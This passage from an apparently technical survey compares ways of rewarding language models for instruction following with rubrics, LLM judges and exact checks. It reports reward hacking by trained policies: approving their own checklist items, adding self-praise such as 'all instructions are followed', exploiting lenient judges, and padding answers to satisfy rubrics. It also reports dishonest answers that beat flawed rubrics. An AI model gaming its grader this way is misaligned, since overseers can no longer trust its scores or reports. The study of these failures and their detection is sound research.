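| 2 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The checklist is far better at recognising complete success but worse on near misses. A near miss earns less on average than a complete success (0.68 against 0.87), so training still favours the complete response. Averaging helps less if the judge makes the same mistake on several items at once.

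### Gains from training on rubrics

In the 2025 checklist study, training on checklist scores was the only method compared that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. The gains included 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test instruction following, and 3 on Arena-Hard. *Rubrics as Rewards*, also from 2025, used rubrics for medical and scientific questions. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites relative gains for that method, over judges that give one overall rating, of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

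*Soft-SVeRL* separates the effect of the checklist from that of the judge. It trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on prompts with IFEval's constraint types, so exact checks could replace either the checklist or the judge. With checklists from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the IFEval score rose by 11.1 points, from 73.9 to 85.0. Exact checks alone raised it to 88.9. Shorter runs compared different checklists:

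| Source of the checklist | IFEval score with GPT-OSS-20B judging | IFEval score with GPT-OSS-120B judging |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true list of constraints | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Exact checks reached 87.2 in the same number of steps. Once the judge was reasonably good, improving the checklist helped more than improving the judge. With the smaller judge, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true constraints added 3.5 points, and then replacing the judge with exact checks added only another 1.3.

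The advantage of asking narrow questions also depends on the judge. After the full training run, the model trained on GPT-OSS-20B's checklist scores reached 84.2 on IFEval, compared with 80.8 for the one trained on that judge's overall verdicts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, overall verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6 against 85.0. The prompts had requirements that are easy to list, so the result may not carry over to a request for a moving speech or a tactful letter.

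Those gains required a separate judge. When Command R7B graded its own responses and each update changed both the writer and the judge, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. The model could raise its reward by approving more items instead of writing better answers. *Soft-SVeRL* stabilised self-grading by also training the model to match known verdicts and penalising it for approving items in responses that failed overall. The best such run reached 77.0 after 100 steps, a gain of about 3 points.

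### A trained judge and two extra criteria

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge specifically for rubrics. Their benchmark has 1,645 prompts, many with long conversations or standing instructions, and the expert who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric. To train a policy, they needed rubrics for many more prompts, so they fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick to write them.

They then trained another copy of the model to grade. Its agreement with experts, measured by F1, a score that reaches 1 when every verdict matches, started at 0.515 and rose to 0.656 after the model learned to imitate experts' written gradings. Reinforcement learning that rewarded matching verdicts raised it to 0.728, about level with the reasoning model o3-mini at 0.723. This second stage was an ordinary case of RLVR because the model's verdicts could be checked against the experts', even though the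 criteria require interpretation.

Training Llama 4 Maverick with this judge raised its average score on AdvancedIF, where a response must meet every criterion, from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its score on MultiChallenge, a separate benchmark of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3. Its IFEval score hardly changed.

In early runs, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", a kind of self-praise that has also misled other judges. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires the last sentence to be complete. They write that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is a comparison of example responses, without counts. Someone also had to notice the self-praise before writing a criterion against it.

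They also found that partial credit can lower performance. Rewarding a response only when it met every criterion produced the average of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for rewarding the fraction of criteria met. The benchmark counts success in the same all-or-nothing way, which favours the stricter reward. Partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, at 64.4% against 56.4%.

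### Wrong verdicts on sound criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with automatically generated rubrics from a collection called RubricHub. Each run used either GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate one. Their exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the whole reference panel rejects, with each criterion counted by its weight:

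$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credit that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credit}}$$

Suppose a later version of the customer reply newly earns 2 points for friendliness and 3 for dealing with the complaint. If all three reference judges reject the verdict that it dealt with the complaint, the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%. If even one of them accepts that verdict, the rate is zero, so the measure probably understates exploitation.

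In the medical runs, the exploitation rate rose by 26 percentage points under the weak judge and showed no upward trend under the stronger one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned more real credit, but their exploitation rates under the weak judge still rose by about 25 points.

Take the earlier checklist item that asks the letter to apologise for the delay and say when the order will arrive. Each of the three kinds of wrong verdict that Mahmoud and colleagues found could occur on it:

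- **Partial credit for a compound criterion.** The judge accepts a letter that apologises but gives no date. Cases in which the judge checked only part of a joint requirement made up 32.9% of all the errors.
- **Unstated content.** The judge accepts "Your order is on its way" because it implies that the order will arrive soon.
- **Loose matching.** The judge accepts a general paragraph about delivery times because it is on the right topic.

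Splitting the criterion in two would prevent the first error. The other two errors are harder to prevent by rewording, since almost any criterion leaves the judge to decide what counts as stating something.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Calling three reference judges for every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each question. They then compute how likely the same policy would have been to write those responses without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the self-internalisation gap is the average of

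$$\ell(y \mid \text{question}) - \ell(y \mid \text{question and rubric}).$$

For example, if the two values are −1.3 and −0.9, the gap is −0.4. As the gap approaches zero, what the policy writes without the rubric gets closer to what it would have written with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap tracked the reference judges' reward closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, at about the time the reference reward peaked, while the training reward kept rising. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a reference reward at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The gap is therefore useful for deciding when to stop training, though stopping late lowered the reference reward only slightly.

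The gap can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because it is measured against whatever the policy writes when it tries to satisfy that rubric. With the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, yet Mahmoud and colleagues found the clearest evidence of incomplete criteria in that setting.

Much of what the medical rubrics require is evidently hard to guess from the question. In the same experiment, the untrained model earned a reference reward of 0.75 when its prompt included the criteria. Without them, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38.

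### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

After medical training with the stronger judge, the reference panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original model when it did not. The panel's ratings without the rubric suggest what had happened:

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
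| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what a judge has to check and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% concerns being correct or leaving something out. Over training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Disclaimer criteria were especially easy to improve on, and the share satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

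The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's writer can list the facts that a good answer contains but can't list every way an answer could be wrong or tedious. The obvious strategy for a policy that can't see the rubric is to mention anything that might be in it. One RubricHub example, printed in *Rubric Dropout*, concerns the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury. Its 16 criteria call for a brief answer centred on the age range, but they also require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two names for the injury, each used at least twice.

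When the policy satisfied more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect barely changed. The extra errors therefore seem to come from the answers being longer. The analysis is correlational, and nobody has yet shown that rebalancing the weights would prevent the decline.

The judges without the rubric were also given criteria. Their prompt told them to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Judges with those instructions will penalise a policy that has learned to include everything. On HealthBench, the same trained model scored higher than the original under the physicians' rubrics, 0.316 against 0.214, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to those prompts slightly worse overall, 4.41 against 4.64. The training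 rubrics clearly gave too little weight to brevity and accuracy, but how much worse the answers became depends on how much a reader values completeness.

### Changing the rubric during training

*Rubric Dropout* tests a method that leaves out random criteria at each training step but always keeps at least three. All the responses in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Dropping criteria leaves the direction of the reward unchanged on average, but it adds the most noise to responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

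The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, which graded the policy on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the reference score first rose and then fell while the training judge's score stayed high or kept climbing. Dropout made the largest difference for Qwen3-8B trained on science questions:

| Criteria dropped | Highest reference score | Average over steps 400–600 | Fall from the peak by step 600 |
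|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training by 7 points, but the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than the late checkpoints with criterion dropout, although finding the peak requires a reference judge. On medical questions, the same method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's late average by only 2 points. Nearly all these results come from one run per setting.

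Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the late average. But dropping about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to represent quality.

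By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current responses lowered the late medical average from 28.2 to 27.0, possibly because a criterion the policy is just learning to exploit also separates responses well.

None of this adds a criterion that the original rubric lacks. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which Mahmoud and colleagues cite, compares pairs of responses during training and writes new criteria from the differences. This could add an item against self-praise soon after the behaviour appeared, without waiting for a researcher to notice. But it would still depend on self-praise being recognised as a fault, and a model writing new criteria could wrongly treat a longer answer as a better one. Scores from different stages of training also stop being comparable unless the designer keeps a fixed rubric for evaluation.

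### Defects in rubrics that models write

A designer can also look for faults in a rubric before training starts. Qin and colleagues built 169 tasks that push a model toward a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, based on documents that report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. Under that rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gives no such figure scored 36.

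Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from 11 models on 150 of the tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score well, and a second model graded it against an honest answer. Claude Opus 5 also checked its own answer against a separate list of what the evidence permits. Depending on the model, 8% to 26% of the rubrics rewarded a dishonest answer at least as highly as the honest one. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. When the researchers supplied rubrics that followed the evidence list faithfully, none of the 45 attacks succeeded, so it is possible to write criteria that withstand at least this attacker.

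Asking the rubric writer to reward faithful use of evidence helped only partly. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Whether the attack defeats a rubric also depends largely on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, the attack defeated some but not all of the six on 27 tasks.

The rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks for dishonesty. Changing that model moved the rate from 33% to 76% with the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores. The rates also don't estimate how often ordinary rubrics fail, since every task required an answer that couldn't be given honestly.

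*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar attacks to repair rubrics, and distinguishes missing criteria from vague ones. A criterion is missing if the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, because an answer that also places Paris in Asia still gets full marks. A vague criterion might ask for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition gets full marks.

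The RubricArmor method repeats a cycle up to seven times. One model writes a bad response that satisfies every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses credit and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

To test the rubrics, Yang and colleagues used them to choose between responses whose relative quality was known. The rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when a model described possible faults without writing a response that had them. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

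They also trained three policies on 2,000 real chatbot requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, some by small margins. The evaluation used LLM judges and did not track reward hacking during training. The repair process also relies on a model to identify serious faults, so any fault the model misses stays in the rubric.

### Where the subjectivity goes

Some criteria remove subjectivity. Two people who disagree about whether a letter is good can usually agree on whether it gives a delivery date. Other criteria are still subjective. Adding "friendly" to a checklist doesn't make it any easier to agree on whether "Hi Sam, so sorry about this" is friendly. *Rubric Dropout* reports that generic items such as "uses clear language" recur across many prompts in its training data, and a judge has to interpret "clear" much as it would have to interpret "good".

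The weights are a matter of judgement too. In the rubric at the start of this section, the good 130-word letter scores 0.9 and the rude letter 0.6. If the shop's web form cuts messages off at 120 words, the owner might raise the weight of the word limit from 1 to 6. The long letter then scores 9/15, or 0.60, and the rude one 11/15, or 0.73. "Refund." also scores higher than the long letter, at 0.67. The verdicts haven't changed, and either set of weights could be right for some shop.

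The choice of criteria probably matters most once the judge is competent. Better lists of criteria improved *Soft-SVeRL*'s results more than perfect grading did, and Mahmoud and colleagues' reversal occurred with strong judges applying the rubric. So it matters who writes the list. In AdvancedIF's benchmark, the person who made the request writes it and knows what the request was for, while in RubricHub a language model writes it by guessing what a good answer contains.

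So a rubric mostly moves subjectivity into the choice, weighting and reading of criteria. This is still useful, because a shop owner who dislikes the letters can find and change the criterion that rewards them, which isn't possible with a single score from a preference reward model. But a response that satisfies an incomplete rubric gets full marks, so the owner has to read the letters to find out that the rubric is missing something.

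## Whether to train on exact checks, on judges or on both

Even with a well-written rubric, a judge has to apply the items that no program can check, and it will get some of them wrong. A designer could instead reward only what a program can check, hoping that a policy that learns to obey word limits will also get better at being friendly when asked. Two research teams tested this idea on the same training set and reached opposite conclusions.

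### Coverage against precision

The case for including a judge is about coverage:

1. Something like half of the constraints in people's instructions, and perhaps more, are soft.
2. Training improves the qualities that the reward measures and tends to neglect the rest.
3. A judge can score soft qualities well enough to improve them.
4. Therefore the reward should include a judge's score for soft qualities.

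The case for leaving the judge out is about precision:

1. A judge accepts many responses that break soft constraints, while an exact check accepts far fewer that break hard ones.
2. A policy learns less from an unreliable reward, and may learn to exploit its errors.
3. Practice at obeying hard constraints also makes a policy better at obeying soft ones.
4. Therefore a reliable score for a narrow set of constraints teaches more than an unreliable score for a broad set.

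Both sides agree that people want soft qualities. They disagree about whether skill transfers from hard constraints to soft ones, and about how accurate a judge has to be. A judge would add only errors if the skill transferred completely, but without any transfer, even perfect checks would not make a letter friendlier. If the transfer is partial, whether to use a judge depends on its accuracy, so a better judge could overturn the conclusion of the precision argument.

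### Averaging code and a judge

Peng and colleagues make the case for coverage. To build their training set, VerInstruct, they had a language model read existing responses and write constraints that those responses already met. Scripts added length limits based on each response's actual length. The result was about 22,000 prompts, and 77.7% of their constraints were soft. The reward is

$$R = \frac{C + L}{2},$$

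where $C$ is 1 if the response passes every exact check and $L$ is 1 if the reasoning model QwQ-32B decides that it meets every soft constraint. Otherwise each is 0.

Suppose the customer prompt asks only for a friendly tone and at most 120 words. If the reward is the average of $C$ and $L$, a friendly letter of 110 words gets 1, a friendly one of 130 words and a curt one of 110 words each get 0.5, and a curt one of 130 words gets 0. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the reward is the product of $C$ and $L$, only the first letter gets a reward above 0, and the other three each have an advantage of −0.58. Multiplying also limits the damage from a lenient judge. If the judge wrongly scored the 130-word curt letter as friendly, the average would rise to 0.5, but the product would stay at 0.

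Peng and colleagues trained Tulu 3 SFT, which is Tulu 3 before preference training, with several versions of the reward. They tested the resulting models on IFEval, Multi-IF and CFBench. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in eight languages. CFBench has 1,000 prompts with both hard and soft constraints, and a language model grades the responses.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
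|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Code alone was the worst reward on all three benchmarks, and it left the model below its starting point on CFBench. Oddly, rewarding only soft constraints did better than rewarding only hard ones even on IFEval, which has no soft constraints. Peng and colleagues suggest that code alone did badly because most of the constraints in their prompts were soft. The choice of judge also mattered. Qwen2.5-72B is larger than QwQ-32B but does not reason before it answers, and it gave up nearly half of the gain on IFEval. (IFEval also served to choose the best checkpoint, so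 those scores are probably a little high.)

The mixed reward did not reduce general quality the way training on checks alone had for Pyatkin and colleagues. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, but it started very low, and the finished Tulu 3 scored 39.9 on the same test. The score of the other model Peng and colleagues trained, a reasoning model, fell slightly from 16.6 to 15.5.

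*Instructions are all you need* supports keeping the exact checks in a mixed reward. Removing them lowered all five reported scores by 1.7 to 6.9 points.

### Training on hard constraints alone

*Precision over Diversity* also used VerInstruct, but divided it into sets with only hard constraints, only soft constraints and a mixture. It trained four models on each set, with Qwen3-32B judging the soft constraints, and gave a reward only if a response met every constraint. These are the average scores over five benchmarks:

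| Starting model | No training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Training on hard constraints alone beat training on soft constraints alone in all four models, but mixed training had a higher average than hard-only training in two of them. The averages therefore don't support the abstract's claim that hard-only training consistently beats mixed training. Three of the five benchmarks also contain only hard constraints, which favours hard-only training. On the other two, which include soft constraints, the results were closer or favoured mixed training. It matched or beat hard-only training in every model on CFBench, and the two were never more than 0.13 points apart on FollowBench.

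The results show that a model can learn a great deal from a small set of hard constraints. They are weaker evidence that the skill transfers to soft constraints, because CFBench and FollowBench contain both kinds and the reported score counts a response only if it meets all of them. Suppose a prompt has one hard and one soft constraint, and the model meets each 70% of the time, independently, so it meets both 49% of the time. If training raises only the hard rate, to 80%, the score rises to 56% even though the model is no better at soft constraints. Only a test that scores soft constraints separately could rule this out.

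### How many violations a judge catches

The precision argument's claim about judges is better supported. The same paper measured the share of violations that each scorer caught, using expert labels of responses to 200 prompts, half with hard constraints and half with soft ones. This test produced the 18.8% and 79.1% figures used earlier to compare an exact check with a judge.

| Scorer | Hard, all at once | Hard, one at a time | Soft, all at once | Soft, one at a time |
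|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 81.2% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 69.2% | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44.1% | 61.7% | 33.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.6% | 59.3% | 20.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.2% | 29.6% | 12.3% | 39.3% |

The judges look much better on precision, which the paper also reports and which is the share of accepted responses that really comply. Qwen3-32B's precision on soft constraints was 74.5% when it graded them all at once. But if 70 of 100 responses comply, a judge that accepts all 70 and 79.1% of the other 30 has a precision of about 75%, close to the reported figure. A judge that accepted every response without reading it would have a precision of 70%.

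Much of the judges' weakness comes from grading several constraints at once. If a judge accepts 95% of good responses, as assumed earlier, grading one constraint at a time raises Qwen3-32B's $J$ from 0.16 to 0.50. Peng and colleagues had their judge grade all the soft constraints in a single pass to save time, so their results probably understate what a judge can contribute. The percentages are rough, since few of the labelled responses can have been violations, and all four judges date from 2025 or earlier.

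### Does precision explain the results?

To test the effect of unreliable rewards, *Precision over Diversity* trained on hard constraints but randomly changed the reward to a pass with a set probability. Noise of up to 10% did no harm, and larger amounts generally lowered performance. The researchers also estimated how much noise would match the violations that the judge missed. With 50% noise, the policy's IFEval score was within half a point of those of policies trained with the judge.

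That fits the view that missed violations explain the judge's poor results, but the added errors were random, so the experiment can't show what happens if a policy learns which violations the judge misses. The paper's account of CFBench is also hard to follow, because it reports that the noisy hard-only policy clearly did better there and then concludes that noisy hard-only training fails to generalise.

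The evidence for reward hacking is indirect too. The soft-only policy earned about 4% more reward during training than the hard-only policy but scored about 2% lower in tests. However, the two policies had different prompts and scorers, and a judge that misses four violations in five gives high scores from the start. Showing that the policy exploited the judge's errors would require grading the training responses with a reference judge.

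Another experiment, intended to show that diversity adds little, increased the number of constraints in each prompt. Performance improved at first and then declined. This is weak evidence about the effect of covering more kinds of request, because several constraints of the same type are no more diverse than one.

The paper explains the supposed transfer with attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each part of its input when it writes the next token. After hard-only training, the policy gave more weight to the request and less to the constraints. After soft-only training, it did the reverse. The researchers infer that the hard-only policy had learned a general skill of following instructions and no longer needed to give the constraints as much weight.

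The drop in attention would fit other explanations equally well. If the hard-only policy had done worse, someone could have cited the same drop to explain why it ignored its constraints. Attention weights also don't establish which parts of a prompt caused a response. A stronger test would change the attention and measure whether the model still followed its constraints. The researchers acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of the skill.

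Their recommended method does not drop soft constraints. It makes two changes to the mixed training set:

- It removes prompts on which the policy never earned a reward during a short trial run.
- It allows at most one soft constraint per prompt, so the judge never has to grade several at once.

With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.79, well above both hard-only and ordinary mixed training. With the filter alone, it averaged 62.73. Prompts that never earn a reward give GRPO no training signal, so the filter may have helped mostly by making better use of each training step. The paper did not apply the same filter to the hard-only set, so it is unclear how much the remaining soft constraints contributed.

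### Seven comparisons on CFBench

*STAIF* trains on soft constraints first and hard ones second. The first stage is preference training, which contrasts a response that meets the soft constraints with three that omit or contradict them, so no judge scores the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. Leaving out either stage gives a comparison like those in the other two papers, and together they provide seven on CFBench:

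| Source | Starting model | No training | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Precision over Diversity* | Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 49 | 47 | 51 |
| *Precision over Diversity* | Qwen2.5-32B | 57 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| *Precision over Diversity* | Qwen3-8B | 55 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| *Precision over Diversity* | Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| Peng and colleagues | Tulu 3 SFT | 63 | 59 | 73 | 72 |
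| *STAIF* | Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 45 | 46 | 51 |
| *STAIF* | Tulu 3 SFT | 29 | 33 | 33 | 35 |

Scores can be compared only within a row. Tulu 3 SFT starts at 63 in one study and 29 in another, probably because Peng and colleagues report the share of constraints met, while the other studies report the share of prompts with every constraint met. When *STAIF* rescored Peng and colleagues' trained model, the model met 72% of constraints but met every constraint on only 33% of prompts.

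Training on both kinds of constraint matched or beat training on hard constraints alone in all seven rows. Some of the differences are small, given that a score near 50% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. CFBench also uses a language model to grade responses, so a policy trained with a similar judge could score higher by learning what both models favor. That concern applies less to *STAIF*, but its policy may have gained from imitating the stronger models that produced its good examples.

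*STAIF* reports that using one kind of constraint in each stage works better than using both kinds in both stages, scoring 87.0 against 84.5 on IFEval and 44.2 against 41.1 on IFBench. Each score comes from a single run, and both benchmarks have only hard constraints, so the results don't show whether the separation helps with soft ones.

The fall from 63 to 59 in Peng and colleagues' hard-only run is still unexplained. Their prompts still contained soft constraints that earned no reward, which could have taught the model to ignore them, whereas *Precision over Diversity* built a set with only hard constraints. But *STAIF* also left unrewarded soft constraints in its prompts, started from the same Tulu model, and saw a rise from 29 to 33. Its prompts had a larger proportion of hard constraints, so less of each prompt went unrewarded. That may explain why the two results differ, but nobody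 has tested it.

### Replacing the large judge with small ones

If a judge's errors are the main obstacle to wider coverage, improving the judge should make mixed training clearly better than hard-only training. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *TinyJudge* with three judges of 0.6 billion parameters each. The team largely overlaps with that of *Precision over Diversity* and reports the same hard-only, soft-only and mixed results, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

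They first trained a separate policy on each of seven kinds of soft constraint. The policies trained on style, structure or meaning scored 49 or 50 on CFBench, and the other four scored 45 to 47. They kept the three best kinds and, for each, trained a small judge on verdicts from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The reward adds the average of the exact checks to the average of the small judges' verdicts. For the customer prompt with its three hard constraints and a friendly tone, a friendly letter that is slightly too long would earn 2/3 + 1, or 1.67, while "Refund." would earn 1.

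For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Scorer for soft constraints | IFEval | CFBench | Average of five benchmarks | Hours for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, hard constraints only | 80.78 | 49 | 57.85 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.48 | 49 | 57.25 | 23.4 |
| Three small judges | 82.81 | 54 | 61.52 | 8.1 |

This is the most direct evidence that coverage helps once the judge is good enough. Specialising the judges also seems to have helped. The CFBench score was 53 with a single judge of 4 billion parameters for all three kinds, and 55 with three judges of that size. It was only 46 with a single judge for every kind of soft constraint.

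However, the gain on CFBench is partly circular, because Zeng and colleagues chose the three kinds of constraint by their CFBench scores. Their headline improvement of 12 points in reward precision comes from the judges with 4 billion parameters, while the smaller ones in the table led Qwen3-32B by about 6 points. That test treats the verdicts of Gemini 3.0 Pro as correct, and Gemini was also used to train the small judges, so they score higher when they copy its mistakes. On IFEval, which avoids both problems, the advantage over hard-only training was 2 points.

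A small judge can be faster than a large one but produce a worse policy. Peng and colleagues trained a general judge with 7 billion parameters on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. It cut the time to score a batch from 180 seconds on eight GPUs to 120 seconds on one, but the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the policy trained with QwQ-32B as the judge.

Specialised judges also lose some of the coverage that justified using a judge. Each new kind of constraint needs another judge, and none of the three assesses whether a response does the task. For example, the response "It's lovely to hear from you, Sam. Refund." is friendly and passes all three exact checks, but it ignores the late order.

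### The conflict over FollowBench

Hard-only training raised FollowBench scores in *Precision over Diversity* but lowered some in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. *MDP-GRPO* provides two more results from ordinary GRPO with exact checks. All three papers report the share of responses that meet every constraint.

| Source | Starting model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Precision over Diversity* | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 69.0 | +7.6 |
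| *Precision over Diversity* | Llama-3.2-3B | 50.4 | 53.7 | +3.3 |
| *Precision over Diversity* | Qwen2.5-32B | 73.1 | 75.1 | +2.1 |
| *Precision over Diversity* | Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 67.8 | +0.5 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 67.7 | 68.9 | +1.2 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 58.7 | 58.4 | −0.2 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 64.1 | −0.6 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 53.8 | 48.1 | −5.7 |
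| Yoon and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | 65.3 | 58.9 | −6.4 |
| *MDP-GRPO* | Gemma-2-2B | 52.9 | 53.2 | +0.3 |
| *MDP-GRPO* | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.8 | 58.9 | −0.9 |

The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters hardly changed in either study. The conflict is only between the large gain for Qwen2.5-7B and the large losses for Tulu 3 and the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning.

The metric does not explain the difference in results, since the studies define it the same way. Their scoring must differ somehow, because Llama-3.2-3B starts at 50.4 in one study and 59.8 in another, but this should affect the scores before and after training alike.

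The constraints are a more likely cause. VerInstruct's constraints come from responses that already met them, so a natural answer that satisfies them always exists. Yoon and colleagues attached 54 types of constraint to requests written without them in mind, and a policy can often satisfy such constraints most easily by saying very little. *MDP-GRPO* also added constraints to existing requests, and its scores barely moved. On ComplexBench, another benchmark, Yoon and colleagues' hard-only training lowered usefulness scores in all five models and raised format scores in four. FollowBench covers both content and format, so gains on one can hide losses on the other.

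The amount of training also differed, but not in a way that clearly favours either study. Yoon and colleagues made up to four passes through 95,373 prompts, or about 380,000 prompts, compared with at most 77,000 in *Precision over Diversity*. But they made fewer updates, about 370 against 600, and used half the learning rate for models without reasoning. They also gave partial credit, while *Precision over Diversity* required responses to satisfy every constraint.

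The details of the algorithm can matter as much as the disputed effect. With the same prompts and checks, one variant in *MDP-GRPO* raised Gemma-2-2B's FollowBench score by 6.8 points, while ordinary GRPO raised it by 0.3.

None of this explains why Tulu 3 got worse and Qwen2.5-7B improved. To find out, someone would have to train the same model on both sets of constraints with the same reward and the same number of updates.

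### Choosing a signal for each requirement

The evidence favours using exact checks wherever they apply and a judge for the rest, if the judge catches enough violations. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, checking the hard constraints with code instead of QwQ-32B raised all three scores. In *Soft-SVeRL*, training on a judge's checklist scores improved instruction following without any exact checks in the reward. *Rufus-Air* combines the two methods, using Python to check length, structure and keywords, and a judge for conditions such as respecting a preference the user stated several turns earlier.

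The choice also depends on how hard the designer optimises the policy, because a longer run gives it more time to learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. No experiment has tested the choices below together, so they are a judgement based on the results so far.

| Requirement | What a program covers | Reliability of the score | Signal for a short run | Change for a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit, keyword or punctuation | All of it | High, if the code matches the wording | Exact check | Also require a real answer to the request |
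| Length of one part, such as an abstract | The counting | Depends on finding the right part | A model finds the part and a program counts | Retest the model on the policy's new responses |
| Common soft quality, such as a formal tone | None | Moderate to good with a trained judge | A judge for that quality, alongside exact checks | Compare with a reference judge and stop when the two diverge |
| Several soft qualities in one prompt | None | Poor if the judge grades them together | Grade each one separately | Keep only those on which the judge catches most violations |
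| Unusual soft quality | None | Unknown until people label some responses | A strong general judge | Move it to a separate stage of preference training |
| Doing the task itself | Little or none | Depends on the task | A judge's yes or no as a condition of any reward | Use a more accurate judge and read samples |
| Taste on which readers disagree | None | No single correct verdict | Comparisons from the people concerned | Stop early and ask them again |

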